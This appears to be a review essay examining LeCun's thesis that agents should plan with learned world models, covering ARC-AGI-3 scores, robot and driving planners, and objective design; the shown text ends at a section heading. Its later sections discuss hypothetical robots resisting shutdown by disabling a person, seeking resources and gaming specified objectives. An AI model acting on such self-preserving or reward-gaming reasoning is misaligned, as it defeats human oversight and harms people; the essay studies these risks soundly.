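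LeCun objects that trial and error wastes experience. He points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI agents need enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation. Silver and Sutton concede that learning in the physical world is slow, but they see this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI that improves itself. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which will test their view in its purest form. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents by reinforcement learning with no human data.

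### Language models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 2 for language-model agents. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. The agent plays a series of small games it has never seen. At each step it receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to act to find out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time, so choosing actions at random scores very low.

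| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the first two scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize reports the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and lists the perfect score in *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

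In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Both are fair tests of whether a language model can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, and by September results under each setup showed that one can.

ARC Prize's analysts also found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic world model, with its own shorthand for object positions, rules and the steps of its plan. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a route planner for a maze game, added models of the guards and patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was planning with a learned world model, in almost exactly LeCun's sense, even though he classed it as an action predictor.

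Zeng and colleagues deliberately made language models work this way with Schema, software that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to search for a plan. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's benefit, because games that went badly were rerun at a higher reasoning setting and the better score counted. Still, nobody retrained the model, so it must already have had most of the ability to work out the rules. The result strongly supports premise 1, because making the model predict and plan greatly improved its score, but it is equally strong evidence against premise 2, because a language model supplied the predictions.

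A defender of premise 2 could answer that these models no longer learn only from human behaviour, since their developers add reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the scores how much each stage of training contributed, but skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee the ability. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test that uses static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

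### Whether LeCun's thesis has narrowed

LeCun could answer these scores with claims he made before they came out. In his April slides, he wrote that learning by predicting the next piece of data, as language models do, works very well for text and other sequences of symbols but fails for "high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data" such as video. In his interview with Gamble, he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists mostly of manipulating symbols. ARC-AGI-3 fits that exception fairly well. Its games have a few thousand cells in sixteen colours, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a short program can describe the rules. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*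 (2026) but said the key question is how robust the ability is.

The evidence doesn't refute LeCun's claim about continuous data, which he made before that evidence appeared. But it does contradict some of his broader claims. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. In one of his April slides, he asked why AI systems can't search for a solution to a new problem and solve it the first time they see it, which they now do within ARC-AGI-3.

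The thesis has therefore narrowed from agents in general to agents that must deal with the physical world or other messy signals. It still covers a lot, including most of the uses that AMI Labs has in mind, but it gives LeCun less reason to dismiss language-model agents that work on computers, where much of the environment is already symbolic. The remaining dispute is also easier to test. The narrower thesis predicts that language-model agents will stay poor at physical tasks even as they master symbolic ones, and experiments with robots provide direct evidence about this.

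### Premise 3: a good enough model can be learned from the senses

Animals are the best evidence for this premise. A cat can't read, yet it plans a jump onto a shelf, so it must have learned or inherited a usable model of how bodies move. Physically impossible events surprise infants before they can do much themselves, and Dupoux and colleagues take this as a sign that infants learn to predict by watching. LeCun cites work by Garrido and colleagues in which a V-JEPA video model learned some intuitive physics from ordinary footage. Gamble adds that a model of how objects fall or liquids pour holds true for any robot, so engineers could reuse it when they change the robot's body.

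Part of the best objection is a point about correlation and causation in LeCun's own paper with Dupoux and Malik. A planner has to know what would happen if it acted, but a video shows only what did happen. A model might learn from footage that people carrying umbrellas get wet without learning that putting down the umbrella would make them wetter. Richens and colleagues list further obstacles, including hidden causes, limited data and the unpredictability of open environments. Their theorem also makes "good enough" a demanding standard, because an agent needs more accurate odds to succeed reliably at longer goals. LeCun told Gamble that he had worked on learning such models for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten, which he blames on trying to predict pixels.

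The most informative tests of the premise would use actions that were absent from the recordings. Researchers could train a model on passive video and a modest amount of robot data, then have it predict which of several pushes will topple a stack of plates in a home it has never seen. They should score rare, damaging outcomes separately, since a good average can hide errors on them. The results would support the premise if accuracy on new actions kept rising as researchers added sensory data, and the planner's success rose with it while the search stayed the same. They would count against it if accuracy levelled off well below what the tasks need, or if every new kitchen required a large new set of recordings.

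### Premise 4: search is affordable

The reason for doubt, given by Dupoux and colleagues, is that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of joints or other parts an agent controls. They put the number of parts at roughly 200 to 300 for robotics and animation. If each of 200 joints could only move forward, move back or stay still, there would be about $10^{95}$ possible commands for a single instant, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Long plans add the difficulties described earlier.

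But a search doesn't have to try every option. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, according to Sequoia Capital, and AlphaGo beat the best human players because trained networks directed its search to a tiny fraction of them. Dupoux and colleagues hope that learning by observation will similarly narrow the search for robots, by grouping thousands of small movements into a few meaningful skills. Go was an easier case, though, because its rules gave AlphaGo a perfect simulator and a program can take a minute to choose a move. A robot holding a hot drink has to act faster than that.

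The ARC-AGI-3 runs suggest that more thinking can sometimes pay for itself. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, and the run cost $49,791. At the highest reasoning setting it scored 62.7% for $26,098, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much cheaper agent, built on an open language model, that forms hypotheses about each game, tests them with short runs of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. These results show that deliberation can be affordable, but not that it can be fast, because the games wait for the player to act.

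To settle the premise for physical tasks, researchers would need to compare planners and policies that use the same total computation across training and use. They would then make the tasks longer and the robots more complex, and record how much computation each planner needs to keep its success rate steady within the time allowed. Computation that grows roughly in proportion to task length would support LeCun. If it grows exponentially even with several levels of planning, agents could use search only occasionally.

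The source of the planner's candidate plans would also matter. If search is computationally feasible only when a policy trained on human demonstrations proposes the candidate plans, premise 4 would be true, but the agent would still depend on imitation.

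## Experiments with robots and cars

LeCun's narrower thesis concerns agents in the physical world, so robots are the obvious place to test it. Few tests isolate the effect of how a robot chooses actions, because competing systems usually also differ in their training data, size and cameras.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta published the best-known case of a robot planning with a learned world model. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it in two stages. They first trained a video encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by having it fill in masked parts of clips in representation space. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the encoded scene changes when a robot arm moves. ("AC" stands for action-conditioned.)

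The second stage used under 62 hours of video from the public Droid collection. This consisted of about 23,000 short recordings of people steering a robot arm remotely, including failed attempts. The model received no rewards, task names or success labels. Each action was seven numbers describing how the gripper moved, turned and opened or closed over a quarter of a second.

A user gives the robot a task by supplying a photo of the desired result. The planner samples 800 possible actions, predicts the scene each would produce, and measures how far each prediction is from the photo in representation space. It refines the sample ten times with the cross-entropy method. The robot then carries out the best action and observes the scene again.

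In the timed tests the planner looked only one action ahead, and an action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. That isn't far enough ahead to work out that a cup has to be gripped before it can be moved. For pick-and-place, the researchers therefore did the long-range part of the planning themselves, by supplying three photos showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

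The team compared it with Octo, an open robot policy trained on more than a million recordings. They trained Octo further on all of Droid by behaviour cloning and gave it goal photos too. Both systems then controlled arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials of each task in each lab.

| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
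| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Reach a point while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Reach a point while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The difference between sixteen and three successes in twenty attempts is too large to attribute to luck, but smaller differences in the table mean little. For instance, the planner did better at picking and placing a cup than at just grasping one, although picking and placing a cup requires grasping it.

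Planning may not have caused the gap. V-JEPA 2-AC also had a much stronger video encoder, and Octo, which dates from 2024, was not the best imitation policy available when the two were compared. A fairer comparison would use an imitation policy built on the same frozen encoder and trained on the same 62 hours of data.

A second comparison is more relevant to LeCun's preference for predicting in representation space. The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating world model from NVIDIA, which they had trained further on Droid. On one graphics card, Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. An eighteen-step pick-and-place would take more than an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. In the lab that tried both, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded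 in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Predicting pixels was plainly the worse choice here, though five minutes is still slow for a pick-and-place.

The robot's performance also depended on the position of its camera. The model has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the arm, often without seeing the arm's base. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all the experiments, and a robot sold to the public couldn't rely on that kind of manual adjustment.

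### LeWAM and the value of a good first guess

The previous section left open whether search requires a manageable amount of compute only when an imitation policy proposes the plans. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. Its October model has only 17 million parameters and learns a JEPA world model and a policy that imitates the recorded actions at the same time, from the same recordings. The policy samples its actions, so when half the demonstrators go through one door and half through another, it proposes both routes rather than their average, which would run into the wall.

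The robot can either act directly from the policy or plan. To plan, it samples several action sequences from the policy, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and adjusts every sequence by gradient descent to bring its predicted outcome closer to the goal image. It carries out the first five actions of the best sequence and then plans again.

In simulation, LeWAM improved on earlier JEPA planners, raising success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% when the goal was 100 steps away. The 46.2% is an average of widely varying results. LeWAM succeeded 82% of the time at moving a cube but only 3.3% of the time at a button puzzle. It also produced about 52 plans a second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel's planner.

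Fu and colleagues tested the policy without search on four tasks with nearby goals. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, and planning raised this to 91.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from two tasks. One was Push-T, the block-pushing task, where planning raised success from 85.3% to 98.7%. On the cube task, the policy alone already succeeded 100% of the time.

They also removed the policy and searched from random actions with the world model alone, which succeeded 84.0% of the time on Push-T and 86.0% on the cube task. Combining the policy and the world model therefore worked better than using either alone on Push-T, but on the cube task planning added nothing to imitation. The policy also makes LeWAM faster because the planner needs to try fewer action sequences. LeWorldModel's planner tries 300 in each of 30 rounds, while LeWAM showed no consistent gain on Push-T from sampling more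 than eight.

Fu and colleagues' headline gains come from simulation. On a physical robot, they ran only the policy, with no planning. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, it succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 28.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$, a large vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence.

An NVIDIA team published a different model in the same month, also called LeWAM, and found a stronger dependence on imitation. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 human demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks. When the planner searched over raw actions, the success rate fell to between 3% and 8% with every world model the team tried. The search found actions that looked good only because the model predicted their results wrongly.

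The remedy was to have the planner search over the policy's random inputs instead of over movements. A policy of this kind turns a list of random numbers into an action, so every candidate is an action the policy might have produced anyway. This improved average success, though not on every task. Success rose from 80.4% to 87.2% at fitting a nut onto a peg but fell from 82.8% to 78.8% at moving a can.

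Free search on Push-T worked for Fu and colleagues but failed badly for Hegde and colleagues, probably because their training data differed in amount and kind. Fu and colleagues had 18,685 recordings, made by replaying expert moves with added errors, so their world model was trained on many bad actions and their consequences. Hegde and colleagues had 206, all from people trying to do the task well. A planner can work without an imitator if its world model has been trained on enough mistakes, but if the data contains only good demonstrations, the planner needs an imitator to keep it close to what those demonstrations cover.

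None of these robot results comes from AMI Labs. Michael Rabbat, now at the company, was a senior author of *V-JEPA 2* while at Meta. October's paper on hierarchical JEPA planning, which the company's researchers co-wrote, used only simulations and recorded robot video. The company has published research, but no results from its planners working in the physical world.

### Does a robot need to imagine the future, or only to learn from it?

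Most robot models that predict the future are not planners like these. A world-action model (WAM) usually starts as a video generator, which developers then train on robot recordings to predict both upcoming camera images and the robot's movements. In the original design, a coffee robot would generate a short video of its arm setting down the cup and output matching movements.

Such a model generates one future and acts on it without comparing the futures of several actions, so it doesn't plan in the sense used here. Generating that future at run time is slow, and in 2026 researchers argued about whether it makes the policy any better.

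In *Fast-WAM* (March 2026), Yuan, Dong and colleagues argued against generating future video when choosing actions. They compared four versions of one six-billion-parameter model. Two generated future video before or while choosing actions. The third, Fast-WAM itself, learned to predict video during training but skipped that step when acting. The fourth never learned to predict video. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, the first two scored 91.3% and 90.6%, Fast-WAM scored 91.8%, and the fourth scored 83.8%. On LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 one-armed tasks, the scores in the same order were 98.0%, 98.5%, 97.6% and 93.5%.

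Yuan and colleagues also had a real robot fold towels. The version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, far below the other three versions. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce its next actions, while the slowest version that predicted the future at run time took 810. The researchers concluded that video prediction helps mainly during training.

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with the same kind of model and harder tests, including LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and wording, among other things.

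| Test | Generates the future when acting | Skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Trained on 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after watching video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The first row agrees with Yuan and colleagues, who had tested only on conditions close to the training data. In the last row, both models had been given video of the new tasks without the robot's commands, but only the model that predicted the future when acting could use the video.

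Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the model has to generate. The video generator starts from pure noise and cleans it up over ten passes. They stopped it after the first pass, before a recognizable picture had formed, and kept almost all of the benefit. Their model, Simple-WAM, makes only that first pass. It scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds, compared with 287 for generating the full video and 62 for generating none. The robot seems to need only the internal signals that the network produces when it begins to predict, not the finished video.

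In October, *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented Just Action Models (JAM), a recipe that generates no video even in training. The network learns to predict a compact description of a later image from the current one, and the researchers remove the predicting part before the robot acts. With Fast-WAM's network, this raised success on a sample of LIBERO-Plus from 55.3% to 64.5% and cut the computation for each training step by an estimated 73%. Training the network to describe the current image instead gave 44.6%, no better than having no extra training task, so the benefit comes from predicting a later image.

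JAM's recipe did much better with other starting networks, scoring 80.0% with an image-editing model and 81.1% with an ordinary vision-language model. These scores are about the same as Simple-WAM's, although JAM predicted nothing at run time. But on the network that both teams used, JAM scored 64.5%, well below Simple-WAM's 79.5%. JAM's high scores came from changing the network, so they don't clearly contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that run-time prediction is a requirement. Yu and colleagues also didn't test new tasks learned from video, where run-time prediction had helped most.

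A November study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, offers an explanation for Fast-WAM's weakness. The model's deeper layers held plenty of information about the future, but the part that chooses actions hardly used it. Erasing that information from this part's input changed the actions less than ordinary random variation does. Adding a small connection between the predictive and action-choosing parts, less than 0.6% of the model's size, raised the score on LIBERO-Plus from 51.5% to 72.0% without any video generation. Some of the weakness that Zhou and colleagues attributed to missing imagination may therefore have come from a poor connection between these parts.

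The starting network seems to matter at least as much as future prediction. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model and added future prediction in four ways. Without prediction, the model scored 71.8% on LIBERO-Plus. Predicting only during training raised the score to 74.1%, and the best design, which keeps a predicting network running beside the policy, reached 76.2%. The benefits were clearer on long tasks and on tasks with moving objects.

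| System | Starting network | Predicts the future when acting | LIBERO-Plus | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Video generator | No | 53.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Fast-WAM, joint version | Video generator | Yes, as video | 67.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Simple-WAM | Video generator | Yes, one pass | 79.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RelayWAM | Video generator | No | 72.0% | Wang and colleagues |
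| JAM | Vision-language model | No | 81.1% (sample) | Yu and colleagues |
| Plain VLA | Vision-language model | No | 71.8% | Ma and colleagues |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Vision-language model, then large-scale robot data | No | 84.4% | Zhou and colleagues |

These scores come from different teams and training set-ups, so gaps of a few points between rows are not meaningful. All the teams that tested it found that learning to predict the future helps a robot policy. Whether the policy should also predict while acting depends on the network and on how much the task differs from those it was trained on. For new tasks, the evidence favours predicting while acting, but most of it comes from one team.

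### The best imitators now

The best performer in that table, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a VLA that does not predict future images. It was trained on far more robot data than the models listed above it, which is also why it beat every version of Fast-WAM at folding real towels, in both success and speed. When Yuan and colleagues trained it without that earlier robot data, the Fast-WAM versions that had learned from video beat it comfortably. Prediction can partly make up for a shortage of demonstrations, and a company with enough demonstrations may not need it.

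Headline scores make these models look more capable than they are. OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA, succeeds at 97.1% of LIBERO tasks but 69.6% of LIBERO-Plus tasks. When only the robot's starting position changes, its success rate drops to 31.9%. $\pi_{0.5}$ handles such changes much better, but its success rate was only 9.4% on LIBERO tasks that Zhou and colleagues had left out of its training. In Fu and colleagues' lab, it pushed the block into place in 3 of 30 trials after further training on 100 demonstrations. Still, according to Kadam and Parsa, companies' general-purpose VLAs can clean homes that were not in their training data.

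The leading VLAs are also moving away from pure imitation. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that trains a robot on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from experts. A value function estimates how much better than expected each action turned out, and the policy learns to favour the better ones, without any search over predicted futures. RECAP's developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

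A newer model in the same family, $\pi_{0.7}$, does use a small world model, which generates pictures of intermediate goals. The policy then produces the movements to reach them. In V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, people supplied the intermediate pictures and the world model chose the movements. $\pi_{0.7}$'s arrangement suits what each part is good at, because a picture of the next subgoal needs to be only roughly right, and the robot needs a new picture much less often than a new movement.

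### Cars

Driving researchers reached the limits of imitation earlier, because human driving data is plentiful and failures can cause serious harm. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation worked well in ordinary traffic, where there were many examples. Adding reinforcement learning, with a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road, reduced failures in the most dangerous scenarios by more than 38%. The improved system was still a policy, so although its training took consequences into account, it did not compare them while driving.

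In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested their planner, PDM-Closed, in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. PDM-Closed follows the centre of the lane and considers fifteen candidate paths, which combine five speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates each path for a few seconds, assuming that other road users keep their present speed and direction. It then scores the results on criteria such as collisions and progress, and takes the best path. PDM-Closed scored above 90 out of 100, far ahead of the learned planners.

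PDM-Closed is a full planner with a hand-written world model and cost function, though people often cite its result as a win for rules over learning. The result supports comparing predicted outcomes, but not learning the model that predicts them. The cost function also closely resembled the benchmark's scoring rule, an advantage it wouldn't have on a real street.

The same study found that how closely a model matched human drivers' recorded routes was a poor guide to how well it drove. The model that predicted those routes best drove badly when it controlled the simulated car, while PDM-Closed drove well but predicted the routes badly. A car that learns only to match recordings has the same problem as the kart racer in the DAgger experiments.

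Learned planners have since caught up on nuPlan, partly by borrowing from the rule-based planner. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an imitation model that nearly matched PDM-Closed by itself. It overtook PDM-Closed when they added a step that shifts the proposed path slightly, scores the variants and picks the best. As in LeWAM, imitation supplies a good first guess and a short search improves it.

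Commercial systems combine more parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those paths before the car follows them. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, is a VLA for cars that writes out its reasoning about a scene before it produces a path. NVIDIA trained it first by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to improve both the reasoning and its agreement with the path. In February 2026, Waymo also announced a world model that generates realistic camera and lidar data. Waymo uses it as a simulator before the car drives, to expose its driving software to events too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, such as a tornado.

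## Specifying the objective, and how search exploits its errors

The driving planner PDM-Closed did well partly because its cost function resembled the benchmark's scoring rule. An agent working in a kitchen has no such rule to copy, so someone has to decide which outcomes are bad and how bad each one is.

The coffee robot is choosing among the same three plans. Each second still carries a penalty of 1, but touching the person now carries a penalty of $w$, which the planner multiplies by the predicted chance of contact.

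| Plan | Expected cost | $w = 10$ | $w = 100$ | $w = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the person | $8 + 0.30w$ | 11 | 38 | 308 |
| Around the table | $14 + 0.01w$ | 14.1 | 15 | 24 |
| Wait until the person has gone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The robot goes straight if $w$ is below about 21, takes the table route if it is between 21 and 600, and waits if it is above 600. Choosing $w$ therefore means deciding how many seconds of delay a collision is worth. The robot needs a similar number for spilled coffee, a scratched table and everything else that could go wrong, because it ignores any outcome that has no term in the objective.

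### LeCun's fixed drives

In LeCun's 2022 design, the fixed intrinsic cost and the trainable critic are both weighted sums:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is a drive that applies whatever the agent is doing. Each $TC_j$ is one part of the critic's estimate of later cost, and it can also steer the agent towards a subgoal. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

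LeCun borrows most of the drives from animals. Hunger would be a cost that rises as the battery runs down, and pain would be a cost for overloaded joints or dangerous heat. Curiosity would lower the cost of new situations, which would give the world model more varied data. For empathy, the cost would fall when the robot perceives joy in nearby people and rise when it perceives their pain. The objective also needs a term for the task itself. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) calls this term the task objective and lists it beside fixed guardrail terms for safety. It measures how far an outcome is from the goal.

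LeCun prefers an objective to a list of programmed behaviours because it takes less engineering and lets the agent handle surprises better. If a chair blocks the usual route, a robot with an objective can look for another one. He wants the intrinsic cost to stay unchanged, to prevent "behavioral collapse" and a drift towards bad behaviour. An agent that could retrain its own cost function could get a perfect score by learning to rate every state as comfortable.

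Fixing a drive such as empathy offers little protection if the configurator can set its weight close to zero. The critic is learned, and the planner relies on it for everything beyond the last step it simulates. The critic's training data consists of stored states, which may include states that the world model only predicted, so the world model's errors can also get into the critic. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed the precise method for training the critic among the details still to be defined.

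LeCun has since emphasized obedience more. In August 2025, Crest Africa reported that he considered "submission to humans" and empathy essential safeguards, along with simpler rules such as not running people over. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he called building drives into AI systems "the only way to make them controllable and safe", but acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated such a system.

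### Why an agent might resist control

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, controls resources and stops people from changing the goal. If a robot with a hunger drive predicts that its owner won't recharge it, it has a reason to persuade the owner to do so, or to get a charger it can use without permission. A robot that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who could damage it, and a curious robot has a reason to escape a dull job.

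Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, put a simpler version of the argument to LeCun in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing else counts. A person has a 1% chance of switching it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. It succeeds with probability 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and always succeeds if it presses it. The best plan is therefore to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

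LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very stupid designer would leave out a safeguard term. Any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button fixes this example, but the designer has to know about the button to add the penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to add each one to the objective.

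LeCun's point about delivery holds for single errands but not for the standing drives in his 2022 paper, because a battery always runs down again. According to a magazine article that LeCun quoted in the debate, he had told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. Three years later, his 2022 paper included hunger in its list of drives.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had written an article with LeCun, doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. That is a good reason for a weak robot not to attack, but a weaker one as robots become more capable. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could shield its off switch instead. Russell pointed out that people want to prevent that too. LeCun added that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives. That may be true of animals, but a subgoal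 in a planner has no separate strength. The search will include pressing the button if doing so improves the plan's total score by even 0.01.

Byrnes considers removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list of drives, but says an AI may not work at all without curiosity. LeCun's recent description of curiosity supports him. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun describes an agent that estimates how reliable each prediction is and tries the actions it is unsure about, much as infants drop toys from a high chair. An agent that never did this would be slow to find the mistakes in its world model. Even without the three drives, an agent with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, would still have incentives to gain resources and avoid being turned off, because both would help it achieve the goal.

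This incentive matters only if the agent can act on it. To do so, its world model would have to represent the off switch and the person's intentions, and its search would have to look far enough ahead to use that information. The robot planners described earlier mostly look a few steps ahead towards a goal image, and they meet neither requirement. Byrnes is writing about much more capable agents, which LeCun also hopes to build.

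### A score for human joy

Empathy could counteract these incentives if engineers could specify it. The cost module must turn each predicted state into a number, and nobody has a formula for joy, so Byrnes guesses that LeCun would train a network to recognise it. People would rate frames from the robot's camera from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The network would learn to predict a combined score, which pain would lower. Engineers would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

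Suppose all five questions have equal weight. A pleasant dinner party might score $8 + 8 + 9 + 3 - 1 = 27$. In Byrnes's example, the AI straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. That scores $10 + 10 + 10 + 10 - 1 = 39$.

The network's output is correct, since the people really are nearby, euphoric and grateful, but the designers asked the wrong questions. Researchers call this specification gaming: satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. A milder case has already happened on Facebook, which once maximised clicks. LeCun, who then worked there, told Russell that the company had since dropped that objective and acted to limit clickbait.

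A commenter under Byrnes's essay proposes scoring outcomes by how people today would judge them if they were fully informed and not manipulated, which would rule out the heroin. Byrnes agrees that it is easy to make the proposal less bad, but he wants a strong reason to believe that the resulting AI would be safe.

Even with good questions, the network can give wrong answers about scenes unlike its training examples. Byrnes imagines an AI whose network gives high scores to films of happy people. While editing such films, the AI finds that certain textures raise the score further, so it plays them on a loop. The critic can fail in a similar way. It learned which costs followed from ordinary situations, but an AI that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic wrongly gives such a plan a very low cost, the planner will prefer it.

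Another commenter objects that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's representation of a scene, not raw video. That might make the network harder to fool with textures. Byrnes replies that people would then have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. He also asks how a fixed cost function can work with a representation that keeps changing as the world model learns. If retraining rearranges the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's representation of an image, a cost function trained on the old arrangement may no longer measure anything useful.

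Byrnes adds that these failures would be worse than ordinary mistakes because the AI's own search looks for them. A network that misjudges one scene in a million would be safe enough if scenes arrived at random, but a planner goes through as many as it can and picks the one with the best score.

### What search does to small errors

Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 50. The planner's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so most fall between 49 and 51. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. That plan will still cost 50, but its estimate will average about 48.5 if the planner compares 10 plans and about 46.8 if it compares 1,000.

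| Plans compared | How much better the chosen plan looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 72,000 | 4.3 |

The last row matches the number of rollouts in the largest search that *WARP-JEPA* describes, though those were repeated refinements, not independent plans. Choosing the lowest estimate introduces bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own, because a plan is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too low. Statisticians often call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

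This problem is fairly mild by itself. The gap grows slowly with the number of plans $N$, staying below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Real plans also differ in quality. If their true costs and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will appear 4.6 better than average. About half of that improvement will be real, so the planner still gains from searching, even though it is overconfident.

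Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a flaw that makes it look 10 points better than average when it is really 5 points worse. A planner that compares 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The planner will almost always choose such a plan if it finds one, so more search makes the result worse here. Byrnes's objection depends on errors of this kind. The calculation doesn't show how common these errors are in a trained cost function, and nobody has been able to measure that for the agents that concern him.

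Gradient descent can find a flaw faster than random sampling does, because a slope that comes from an error looks the same as a slope that comes from a real improvement. (Methods that limit how hard a planner optimises have a section of their own below.)

### Exploiting the world model

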